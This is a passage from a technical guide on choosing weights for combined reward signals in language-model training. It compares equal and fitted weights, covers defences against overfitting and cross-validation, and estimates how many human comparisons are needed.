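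Equal weights are surprisingly hard to beat. In OpenAI's experiment, five round numbers set by hand came within about a point of the fitted weights. Psychologists had found something similar decades earlier. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares equal weights with regression on several prediction problems. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for three of them. "Cross-validated" means the researchers tested the regression on people they had not used to fit it.

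| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, same people | Regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The last two columns show the overfitting. With 90 students and ten predictors, regression's correlation fell from 0.69 on the data used for fitting to 0.57 on new people, slightly below what equal weights achieved. With 861 patients it didn't fall at all, and regression did much better than equal weights.

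Dawes also tried random weights with the correct signs. These gave average correlations of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.39, close to those from models of the experts' own judgments. Much of the accuracy evidently came from having the right signs.

Totals with quite different weights often rank things in much the same order. Dawes gives an example in which X and Y are unrelated variables, and X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Similarly, if people's true weights on two unrelated signals are 2 and 1, a developer who uses 1 and 1 will still rank about 90% of pairs correctly, assuming that the signal differences are roughly bell-shaped. A regression on few labels can easily give weights that are further from the true ones than these equal weights are.

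Dawes cites a rule of thumb that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it beats equal weights on new cases. For 20 signals, that would be 300 to 400. His outcomes were mostly numerical, and a comparison gives only a winner, so fitting a reward probably takes more. (The next section covers learning curves, which answer this for a particular data set.)

### When equal weights do badly

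The argument depends on the signals not conflicting. In the example with true weights of 2 and 1, suppose the two signals have a correlation of −0.8, so that a more accurate response is usually less friendly. Equal weights then rank only 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% if the correlation were 0.5. An earlier section recommended selecting pairs in which the signals conflict. Equal weights do worst on those pairs, which is another reason to make the held-out set a random sample.

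Useless signals also make equal weights less accurate. If four of 20 uncorrelated signals matter equally and the other 16 are noise, weighting all 20 equally ranks only about 65% of pairs as the four good signals would. Experts had picked Dawes's predictors, such as test scores and college grades, because they were known to be relevant, whereas a long list of criteria written by a language model has not been screened this way.

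A plain sum counts duplicate components several times. Dawes describes how Denver chose a police bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree on how much to value stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, so two researchers weighted them equally. The chosen bullet did better than the standard one on all three, and the city adopted it. But ballistics experts' ratings of the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power. The city may have wanted that weighting, but nobody seems to have chosen it deliberately.

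### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 graders and reward models whose accuracy differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so equal weights should do badly. The gain of up to 11.2 points from fitted weights, mentioned earlier, came from what they call "oracle" methods, which fit the weights to the labels of the same answers used for testing. That gain is therefore an upper limit on what better weights could achieve, and part of it may be overfitting.

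The average drop of 20.1% came from fitting on 1% of the labels, or five to ten questions, which is fewer than the number of judges. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer from 100 candidates. Naive Bayes weights each judge by its own record on the labelled answers.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer, no judges | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
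| Logistic regression, 1% of labels | 70.5% | 55.9% | 72.1% |
| Naive Bayes, 1% of labels | 67.4% | 47.2% | 60.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% |

On the maths questions, the regression did worse than ignoring the judges. It also did worse than a plain average of the judges on all three sets, since Weaver, the researchers' own method, beat that average by at most 10.1 points.

A simplified case shows how Weaver can get weights from the judges' agreement with one another. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and each judge is equally likely to misjudge either kind. If two judges with accuracies p and q make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The rate of agreement, A, is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

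2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of 2A − 1 are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1 for the first judge. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

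The square root could also be −0.8, which would make all three judges worse than chance. Both answers fit the agreement rates equally well, so the method has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance. In the full version, Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate each judge's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers, and search for the values that best match all the pairwise agreement rates at once.

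They still use the labelled 1% to estimate what share of answers is correct and to choose the score above which a judge's verdict counts as "yes". In one test, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% when they used 1% of the labels and 87.5% with 5%. Using more labels did not raise accuracy further. A small set of labels was enough to estimate these few values, although it had been far too small to fit 33 weights.

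The weak point is the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose the first two judges are copies of each other and right 70% of the time, while the third is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third judge on 66% of answers. The same calculation then estimates an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 66% for the third judge, which is actually the best. Real judges are seldom exact copies, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of extra judges to shared biases on hard examples.

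A more basic difficulty is that the signals in a combined reward measure different things, such as accuracy, friendliness and length, whereas all 33 judges were assessing whether an answer was correct. Agreement among the signals therefore can't show how much people care about each. If ten of 12 signals happened to track length, the method would treat length as the truth. The method is useful for combining graders that check the same proposition, but human judgments are still needed to decide how much that proposition should count.

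### What learned weights added in a larger data set

Fan and colleagues had enough labels for learned weights to work. They fitted the weights on 417 prompts and tested on another 521. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the total score ranked every response correctly, with two open models as graders. The official weights are 3 for criteria marked as hard and 1 for the others.

| Form of the scores | Mistral-7B: equal | Official | Learned | Qwen3.6-27B: equal | Official | Learned |
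|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Yes or no | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
| Wins and losses against other responses | 70.63 | 70.25 | 72.17 | 78.69 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| Clipped | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

The learned weights won in nine of the ten settings, but the training loss was the same for all five forms of the scores, so the ten settings amount to only two fits, one for each grader. In seven of the nine wins the margin was ten prompts or fewer, and in the remaining setting the learned weights lost by one prompt.

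Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by adding up the true labels with the official weights, yet those weights did no better than equal ones in six settings, because they were applied to a grader's scores instead of the true labels. A criterion on which the grader gives extreme scores already has extra influence, and tripling those scores can let one mistake decide the ranking. The official weights did help both graders when the scores were reduced to yes or no, which is the form the labels take. Fitted weights can therefore be right even when they differ from what people value, because they also correct for how the signals behave.

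This also limits what the experiment shows about human preferences. The network was learning to undo a grader's distortions of a known formula. Fitting what people choose is harder, because people are inconsistent and nobody knows the formula behind their choices.

The network has 609 parameters and produces a separate set of weights for each prompt. To limit overfitting, Fan and colleagues initialised it to give equal weights and used cross-validation to choose the regularisation and the number of training steps. Stopping training early keeps the weights close to equal.

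With the weaker grader, changing the scores helped more than changing the weights. For each prompt, the researchers sorted all the scores into a low and a high group, took the median of each group, and moved any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. This clipping needs no labels. With equal weights, it raised accuracy from 75.82% to 80.23%, while learning weights for the raw scores raised accuracy only to 76.20%. With the stronger grader, clipping under equal weights made no real difference on the same test.

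Clipping also helped in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with equally weighted criteria and repeated each run with three random seeds. The model's average on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with clipped scores. A developer with few labels should probably check for extreme scores before fitting any weights.

### Fewer signals and a penalty

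The most reliable defence against overfitting is to fit fewer weights. A developer with 20 signals can sort them into four families, such as accuracy, safety, style and length, add up the signals in each family with equal weights, and fit one weight per family. By Cover's formula, the chance that four weights can perfectly fit 40 random labels is about one in 50 million.

The developer has to choose the families without looking at the labels, because picking the signals that did best on the labels is itself a kind of fitting. With 50 comparisons, the best of 20 useless signals will typically match about 63% of the labels by chance.

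The next defence is a penalty, which stops weights from growing without limit. The fit minimises

(sum of the logistic losses) + (λ/2) × [(w₁ − c)² + … + (wₙ − c)²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and c is the value towards which it pulls the weights. Most software uses c = 0. A very strong penalty of this kind doesn't lead to equal weights. It makes all the weights tiny, but their ratios approach those of the average signal differences between preferred and rejected responses, the same ratios that partial least squares gives. With few labels, those averages are noisy too.

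Pulling the weights towards a common value makes equal weights the default, and the fitted weights move away from it only if the labels support the change. The developer doesn't need to know the common value in advance. They can add one more column to the regression, the sum of all the standardised signal differences, and leave that column's weight out of the penalty. If the software penalises every column, multiplying the extra column by 100 has nearly the same effect.

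A penalty that pulls the weights toward a common value has less effect as the number of comparisons grows. As a rough example, suppose the common value is 0.4 and a fit without the penalty would give one signal a weight of 1.2. If the signals are unrelated and each comparison carries 0.2 units of information about the weight, 50 comparisons carry 10 units. With a penalty strength of λ = 10, the fitted weight moves 10/(10 + 10), or half, of the way from 0.4 to 1.2 and ends at 0.8. With 500 comparisons, which carry 100 units, it moves 100/110 of the way and ends at about 1.13.

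Pulling the weights towards zero makes more sense when the developer is adding rules to an existing reward model whose weight is fixed at 1. Giving the rules zero weight then leaves the reward model unchanged, which was the purpose of OpenAI's weight decay.

To choose λ, the developer can try values such as 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and compare their logistic loss under cross-validation. Accuracy is a worse guide because with 50 comparisons it changes in steps of two percentage points, so several values will tie. The lowest loss is often so close to its neighbours that chance could explain the difference. A cautious rule is to choose the strongest penalty whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest.

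Some programs take 1/λ instead of λ, and some average the losses instead of summing them, which changes how strong a given λ is. By default, popular libraries also apply a moderate penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, so a developer who thinks they have fitted without one should check.

### Sign constraints and added noise

Requiring every weight to be at least zero limits overfitting considerably. Requiring a positive weight on accuracy is equivalent to adding a comparison between two responses that differ only in accuracy, in which the more accurate one wins. With 20 signals, the sign constraints therefore act like 20 extra comparisons that nobody had to label. If the signals are unrelated to each other, Cover's formula applies with 20 added to the number of comparisons. Non-negative weights can then fit 20 random labels perfectly half the time, while unconstrained weights always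 can. For 40 random labels, the constraints reduce the chance of a perfect fit from 50% to 0.4%. How well this protects against overfitting depends on how well the developer knows the correct sign of each weight.

Another option is to add noise to the scores during the fit. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Before the Rollout Ends* for graders that read an AI coding agent's unfinished work and predict whether it will pass its software tests. The graders scored each attempt from 1 to 5 on several criteria. A stronger language model had written the criteria and proposed weights, but its weights tended to overweight secondary behaviour.

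The researchers made 200 copies of the scores. In each copy, every score had a 10% chance of going up by one point and a 10% chance of going down by one. They then searched for the weights that ranked the most pairs of attempts correctly on average across the copies. These small changes reverse the order of a pair in many copies if the right attempt leads by a small margin, but rarely if it leads by a wide one. Averaging over the copies therefore favours weights that don't depend on small margins.

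Their search also used two of the defences above, allowing no negative weights and at most six nonzero ones. It started from 12 different sets of weights. From each, it changed one weight at a time and kept the value that worked best, then tried swapping a criterion in use for an unused one.

The new weights ranked 72.88% of 3,410 held-out pairs correctly, against 66.41% for the weights the language model had proposed. But Yao and colleagues split the data by pair, so the same attempts appear in both the fitting and test sets, which makes the test too easy. When they used the criteria and fitted weights to train a model, the scores agreed with the software test results on only about 60% to 65% of pairs. That drop may have causes other than overfitting, because the model was changing as it trained and the researchers counted ties as errors. They also didn't report a fit without the noise,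 so how much the noise contributed is unknown. The labels came from software tests, which are more consistent than people.

Adding noise should help in theory. In a least-squares fit, adding random noise with variance v to every signal increases the expected squared error by v × (w₁² + … + wₙ²), which acts as a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Artificial noise of the same size on every signal therefore has much the same effect as an ordinary penalty. Noise is more useful when it imitates each grader's real errors. A developer can run each grader several times, or reword its question, and use the different scores as the noisy copies. The fit will then penalise a grader's weight more heavily if its scores change between runs.

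### Nested cross-validation

Every defence so far involves a choice, such as which penalty to use or how much noise to add. If the developer makes that choice by cross-validation and then reports the best result, the report will be too optimistic, because the winning setting was partly lucky. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the choice inside each split:

1. Divide the prompts into five parts, and set one part aside.
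2. On the other four parts, run the whole procedure, including a separate cross-validation to choose the signals and the penalty.
3. Fit the weights on those four parts with the chosen settings, and test them on the part set aside, next to equal weights.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the results.
5. Run the whole procedure once more on all the prompts to get the weights to use.

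With five parts in each loop and ten penalties to try, this takes about 250 small fits, which a laptop can handle easily.

The average from step 4 describes the procedure, not the final weights, which are fitted to somewhat more data. If the procedure picks a penalty of 1 in one split and 1,000 in the next, there is probably too little data to choose a penalty, and the stronger one is safer.

A developer can test the procedure by replacing each human choice with a coin toss and running all five steps again. Held-out accuracy should then be close to 50%. If it is consistently higher over several runs, information is leaking from the test parts into the fit, perhaps because someone selected the signals using all the labels.

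### Refitting on resampled data

Held-out accuracy measures the combined reward as a whole, so it can be high even when some of the weights are little better than guesses. To find those weights, the developer can draw prompts at random, allowing repeats, until the new data set is the same size as the original, and then fit the weights again. As with held-out sets, each prompt has to keep all its comparisons. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of values for each weight. In this invented example, the last two signals are graders that both check for an apology.

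| Signal | Weight in the original fit | Share of refits with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | under 1% |
| Clear next step | 0.30 | 2% |
| Friendliness | 0.10 | 31% |
| Apology, first grader | 0.45 | 18% |
| Apology, second grader | −0.25 | 30% |

The weight on friendliness changes sign in almost a third of the refits, so these labels don't show whether people liked or disliked friendliness. The developer can drop the signal, or give it a small positive weight if there is good reason to think friendlier is better.

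The two apology graders give nearly the same scores. Their weights often change sign, but if one rises whenever the other falls, their sum may stay close to 0.20. The developer should average the two scores into one signal. Dropping both because their weights look unstable would remove something people care about from the reward.

The refits need a penalty even if the original fit doesn't. A resample of 40 prompts contains only about 25 different ones on average. With one comparison per prompt and 20 signals, some set of weights would fit 25 random labels perfectly 99.9% of the time, so most refits without a penalty would produce enormous weights. This check also works better without sign constraints, because a constrained weight stops at zero instead of changing sign.

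Unstable weights matter less if the refits rank new responses in the same order. The developer can score a few hundred unlabelled pairs with each refit and count how often the refits give the same response the higher score. If they agree on 95% of pairs, the exact weights make little difference for responses like those. If they agree on only 75%, the choice between refits is largely a matter of chance, and equal weights are safer until there are more labels.

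## Deciding how many human judgments to collect

As a rough guide, fitting ten weights takes a few hundred comparisons, and showing that the fitted weights beat equal weights can take more than a thousand. The number depends on how many weights there are, how consistent people are, and how far their true weights are from equal. OpenAI's figure of about 300 prompts per category came from synthetic rankings that never contradict one another, so it may not hold for human judgments.

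### How the error shrinks

The standard theoretical result is that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that a fit of d weights to n comparisons has an error of at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where δ is the chance that the bound fails and C is a constant they leave unspecified. The error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted reward gap between two responses, taken over the labelled pairs. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Keeping it the same with twice as many signals takes about twice as many.

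The result assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the developer's signals, that those signals stay fixed during the fit, and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The signals and weights must also be bounded, and C grows quickly with the bound because a comparison with a nearly certain winner carries little information.

The bound also covers only the kinds of pairs that people labelled, because other pairs may depend on weights that the labels don't determine. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao constructed a case with four possible responses in which the one with the highest fitted reward has, on average, a true reward at least 0.1 below that of the best response, however many comparisons there are. They propose lowering the estimated reward of responses that the labelled pairs cover poorly.

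A developer can get usable numbers by replacing the unknown constant with the usual large-sample approximation for logistic regression. Suppose the signals are unrelated and the true reward gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that a perfect reward would match about 73% of people's choices. The table shows the share of choices on new pairs that the fitted weights would match under these assumptions.

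| Comparisons used for fitting | 10 signals | 20 signals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.4% | 68.3% |
| 200 | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| 400 | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| 1,000 | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| Unlimited | 73.0% | 73.0% |

The approximation is somewhat optimistic in the top row, especially for 20 signals.

The number of comparisons a fit needs to beat equal weights depends on how unequal the true weights are. If their standard deviation is half their mean, equal weights match 70.1% of choices, and the fit overtakes them at about 90 comparisons with ten signals and 190 with twenty. If it is a third of their mean, equal weights match 71.6%, and the fit needs about 200 comparisons with ten signals and 430 with twenty, or roughly 20 per signal, which is close to the rule of thumb that Dawes cites.

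Each doubling of the data roughly halves the gap between accuracy and 73%. Accuracy improves faster than the weights do because small errors in the weights reverse the ranking only of close pairs, on which people are nearly evenly split.

A developer can use this pattern to extrapolate a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the amount of data used for fitting. The developer fits the weights to random subsets of different sizes, for example 50, 100 and 200 prompts, repeats this many times, and tests every fit on the same held-out pairs. If accuracy rises from 68% at 100 comparisons to 70% at 200, the next 200 should add about one point, and all the labels after that should add about one more. The test set may be too small to distinguish 68% from 70%, which would make this estimate unreliable.

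Asking people to rank several responses also gets more information from each prompt. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that the common method of splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting those converges on the right weights, but fitting the probability of the whole ranking needs less data for the same accuracy when there are many rankings. They cite advice not to ask anyone to rank more than seven options.

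### Learning curves on real judgments

Ryan and colleagues trained AutoMetrics, their system for combining graders and text metrics, on 5 to 160 human judgments for sentence simplification and on up to 640 for chat responses and code completion. On all three tasks, agreement with people levelled off at about 80 judgments. With fewer, results varied widely depending on which examples were used for training.

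The system keeps only five signals by default, which helps explain why 80 judgments were enough. By the approximation above, 80 comparisons determine five weights about as well as 180 determine ten. Also, most of the judgments in these tests were ratings, which carry more information than comparisons.

The curve can flatten while the combined score is still poor. On code completion, the system's rank correlation with people's judgments was about 0.15, equivalent to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. More labels would not help much there, because the signals don't capture most of what made programmers accept or reject a suggestion.

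Giving the regression more signals made it worse when there were few human judgments. Ryan and colleagues compared a pool of newly written graders with a broader pool that also included up to 48 existing metrics. On code completion, the new graders alone did better with 10 or 20 judgments. With plenty of judgments, the broader pool's performance levelled off higher on all three tasks. Many of the existing metrics had little to do with the task, and a few will match a small set of judgments by luck. The system therefore leaves out the existing metrics by default when it has fewer than 80 judgments.

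The two smallest data sets showed the same effect. With 57 training examples for product descriptions, adding the existing metrics lowered the rank correlation from 0.503 to 0.474 on development data. With 37 examples for travel plans, it fell from 0.433 to 0.329.

The next table compares rank correlations on test data. The boosted trees are a flexible model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The fine-tuned network is ModernBERT-large, trained to predict the human judgment from the text.

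| Method | Simplification | Chat | Product descriptions | Code completion | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on existing metrics | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| Best single existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.160 | −0.034 |
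| AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

The more flexible models did badly, but the boosted trees combined a different set of signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fitting method. Choosing one existing metric worked nearly as well as AutoMetrics on chat and code completion. In a separate comparison on development data, keeping one signal instead of five made almost no difference to the correlation on chat (0.393 against 0.387) but lowered it from 0.474 to 0.353 on product descriptions. Some tasks don't have enough distinct, useful signals to justify fitting several weights.

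Travel plans, the smallest data set, gave the least reliable result. The same 37 training examples produced a useful score with only one of the two graders. The figure of −0.034 has a margin of ±0.17, and the fine-tuned network's 0.223 has one of ±0.20, so the data hardly distinguish these two methods.

Repeated attempts at the same prompt add less information than attempts at different prompts. In another experiment, Ryan and colleagues had an airline customer-service agent attempt 25 training tasks eight times each, which gave 200 labelled attempts. Two of the five selected signals got negative weights, and the system deleted them. The researchers suspect that with so few tasks, the signals had begun to capture quirks of those tasks. The remaining three signals were still useful. When their combined score guided an automatic search for better agent instructions, the agent's completion rate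 on 25 new tasks rose from 60% to 72%. A search guided by the true outcomes gave 68%, which is too close to 72% to show that either search was better.

### When a richer model is worth its labels

A weighted sum can't represent every pattern in the grader outputs. The most flexible alternative is a table that records, for each combination of outputs, how often people preferred the first response. Seven graders that each output "first", "second" or "tie" have 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations, most of which will never appear in a small data set. A weighted sum of the same graders has only seven weights to fit.

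*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared the two approaches with seven graders on four benchmarks, using 20 to 800 labelled examples for fitting. The simple models, which included both plain averages and fitted weights, had lower error in 16 of 20 settings, and in 11 of those 16 the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. The table was not clearly better in any setting.

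The mean squared errors below are for the most labels and all seven graders. On the three benchmarks that use comparisons, always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25. SummEval uses coherence ratings of summaries.

| Benchmark | Examples for fitting | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.245 | 0.184 | 0.211 |
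| SummEval | 800 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.245 |

Fitting weights made a large difference only on LLMBar, where equal weights did little better than guessing. On Arena100K, which consists of real users' votes between chatbots, fitted and equal weights had the same error. Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 400 lowered the selected simple model's error there only from 0.237 to 0.232, while on LLMBar, increasing it from 20 to 300 lowered the error from 0.221 to 0.183.

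The three comparison benchmarks include every pair twice, once in each order, so a budget of 400 examples contains only about 200 separate judgments. The budgets also leave out the labels that the researchers used to rank the graders and to choose between fitted models. On LLMBar, ranking and choosing took 200 more examples, even when the fit used only 20. For a limited total, Zhu, Xie and Rao suggest splitting the labels 1:2:1 between ranking the signals, fitting and choosing a model. The exact split hardly matters, since the error changed by at most 0.002 across the four they tried.

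The table performed best when the researchers constructed data to suit it. In one case, the right answer depended on a parity pattern in six graders' outputs, such as whether an odd or even number of them said "yes", so no grader was informative by itself. With 16 labels, about 77% of test examples had a combination of outputs missing from the fitting data, and the table's error was 0.224. By 512 labels, every combination had appeared, and the error eventually fell to 0.061.

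Human preferences may contain milder interactions, such as caring about tone only when the answer is correct. A product signal, like OpenAI's class signals, can capture one of these with one more weight. Adding products for every pair of graders is harder to justify, because it left the error unchanged or raised it slightly on the four real benchmarks.

### Getting more from each comparison

**Choosing the next pair.** An earlier section described how to select informative pairs before anyone labels them. A developer can do better by refitting after each answer and choosing the pair whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain. If H is the information collected so far about the weights and x is the difference in signals between two responses, that pair has the largest value of

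xᵀH⁻¹x

Suppose the answers so far carry 10 units of information about the weight on accuracy and 2 about the weight on friendliness. A pair that differs by 2.0 in accuracy alone scores 2.0²/10 = 0.4. A pair that differs by 0.5 in accuracy and 1.5 in friendliness scores 0.5²/10 + 1.5²/2 = 1.15, so the developer should ask about the second pair.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to learn individual users' weights. With the rule, 15 comparisons gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random. The users were simulated, though, and may have answered difficult questions more consistently than people do.

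If people never made mistakes, choosing questions carefully could save far more judgments. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights, and Shi and Knox choose questions that divide the remaining region roughly in half. The number of questions grows as n log κ for n signals, where κ increases with the precision required. Halving the error with ten signals would take on the order of ten more questions, instead of four times as many. But one wrong answer permanently removes the true weights from the region. Their method also requires pairs whose signals differ by exactly the right amounts, which are hard to produce in text.

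*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used selected questions in much larger numbers. It fitted weights for tasks such as setting pandemic restrictions, using imagined outcomes that differed in at most two features. It used 1,000 simulated preferences without errors or 2,000 with errors. Simulated preferences are easy to generate, so these numbers are not minimums. Nobody has tested whether people can judge such imagined outcomes reliably.

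*Beyond Labels* (2026) fitted a classifier with 301 weights to predict whether words have positive or negative connotations. This took about 1,300 questions when people labelled one well-chosen word at a time, but only around 200, about 85% fewer, when they ranked a set of words or selected one from it. Time falls by a smaller percentage because ranking several items takes longer than labelling one, and ranking long responses takes longer still.

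**Using other people's weights.** A developer who has earlier labellers' weights can pull a new person's or group's weights towards their average instead of towards equal weights. Suppose people's weights on a signal typically differ from the average by 0.3. Knowing that average then provides 1/0.3², or about 11, units of information. This is as much as about 55 comparisons provide at 0.2 units each, the rate in the previous section's example.

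Shenfeld and colleagues also learn the signals from other people's choices. They arrange the choices in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, then find a few "base rewards" whose weighted sums reproduce the grid. A new user needs only one weight per base reward, which ordinary penalised logistic regression can fit. With 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards helped little.

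In tests with simulated users, responses chosen with the fitted weights beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 answers from the user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Other people still have to do much of the labelling. The simulated data set had 84 users with 100 preferences each, 8,400 in all.

In one test, researchers fitted weights to 15 comparisons from each of 28 volunteers and used them to personalise responses from GPT-4o. In 15 more comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). The study had no control in which people saw responses personalised for somebody else, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would have liked.

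**Keeping a range of plausible weights.** A Bayesian fit assigns a probability to each possible set of weights and updates it after each judgment. Suppose the weight on accuracy is known to be 1, and the weight on friendliness is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. Someone judges ten pairs in which one response is 1.0 friendlier and 0.5 less accurate, and picks the friendlier one seven times. The probabilities of the three friendliness weights become 8%, 31% and 61%. Their average is now about 0.76, but reporting only a single best estimate would hide the considerable doubt that remains.

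*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 16 to 29 reward weights at a time. It used the average of the plausible weights to blend versions of a model, each trained on one reward. After as few as 10 comparisons, simulated users preferred this blend to an equally weighted one on all three tasks. After 100 comparisons, it won 92% of decided contests for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories.

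A plain maximum-likelihood fit, with non-negative weights but no pull towards equal weights, beat the more cautious Bayesian version on all three tasks. After 100 comparisons on radiology summaries, the Bayesian version won only 28% of decided contests against the plain fit. The simulated users had strong preferences, and the researchers kept only answers that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. Both conditions favour a less cautious fit, so a developer with inconsistent human labellers should not expect the same result.

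Developers can also use the ranges to tell when they have too little data. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But ranges computed without any comparisons were about as wide and as reliable, so after 10 or 25 comparisons the developer has learned little about any single weight, even if the blend already beats equal weights.

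### Testing can cost more than fitting

A small held-out set gives only a rough estimate of how often the fitted weights agree with human judgments. If they match 75% of 100 held-out comparisons, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 8.5 points either way. Narrowing it to two points either way takes about 1,800 comparisons.

Comparing two sets of weights on the same pairs, as the previous section did, is more efficient, but small gains still take many labels to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons is roughly

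7.84 × (share of pairs on which they disagree) / (gain)²

If two weightings disagree on 15% of pairs and one is three points more accurate, this gives 7.84 × 0.15/0.03², or about 1,300.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because both weightings rank the same response higher on the other 85% of pairs. A developer can compute the signals for a large number of unlabelled pairs, find the pairs that the two weightings rank differently, and ask people to judge a random sample of only those.

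| Real gain in accuracy | Random pairs needed | Pairs needed if people judge only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 470 | 70 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 200 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 440 |
| 1 point | 11,800 | 1,760 |

The developer must finalize both sets of weights before selecting the pairs, and needs a new sample of pairs after refitting. This test also doesn't measure overall accuracy, which requires random pairs. All these numbers are calculated assuming one comparison per prompt.

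*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) shows that it can take a very large number of human judgments to tell two reasonable models apart. It compares linear regression with a new model of how people turn scores on several criteria into an overall rating. In one data set, drawn from reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each review scored three criteria. The difference between the models was not statistically significant even with 47,000 samples, though a few dozen reviews would have been enough for a rough fit of three weights.

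### A budget for ten signals

Suppose a developer has ten signals and the conditions behind the first table hold, with true weights whose standard deviation is half their mean. The developer has already checked the graders against separate yes-or-no labels. A reasonable plan is:

| Purpose | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Random pairs for a first fit | 100 |
| Repeats of those pairs, to measure consistency | 50 |
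| Further fitting pairs, chosen where the first fit is uncertain | 200 |
| Random held-out pairs, to estimate overall accuracy | 200 |
| Held-out pairs on which fitted and equal weights disagree | 200 |
| **Total** | **750** |

At three minutes each, this takes about 38 hours of labelling. More than half of it goes on testing and consistency checks.

The developer can use the first 150 comparisons to decide whether to collect more. If people often reverse their own choices, the developer should clarify the instructions before buying more labels. If the learning curve is flat and accuracy is well below the limit set by people's consistency, the developer should spend the money on new signals instead.

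Weights fitted to 300 comparisons should match about 72.0% of new human choices, against 70.1% for equal weights. The 200 random held-out pairs will measure that accuracy to within about six points. The fitted and equal weights should disagree on about 17% of pairs, and the fitted weights should be right on about 55% or 56% of those. Detecting that difference reliably at the usual significance level would take more than 600 judged disagreements. With 200 judged disagreements, the developer has only about a one in three chance of a significant result.

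But a developer who only has to choose between two sets of weights doesn't need proof. With 200 judged disagreements, the better set has about a 94% chance of winning the majority, and choosing wrongly would lower accuracy by less than two points. Publishing a claim that fitting helps still requires the larger test.

If the budget allows only 150 comparisons, the developer can group the ten signals into four families and use 100 comparisons to fit one weight per family. People can then judge 50 pairs that the fitted weights and equal weights rank differently. Four weights fitted to 100 comparisons have about the same estimation error as ten fitted to 300. However, signals in the same family must share a weight, even if people care much more about one than another.

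## Moving fitted weights to new kinds of prompts

Weights that work on one kind of prompt can rank responses badly on another. An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal this, because its prompts come from the same source as the ones used for fitting. A developer who fitted weights to general chat and wants to train on medical or customer-service prompts needs to check the weights on those prompts separately.

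### Three reasons why weights fail

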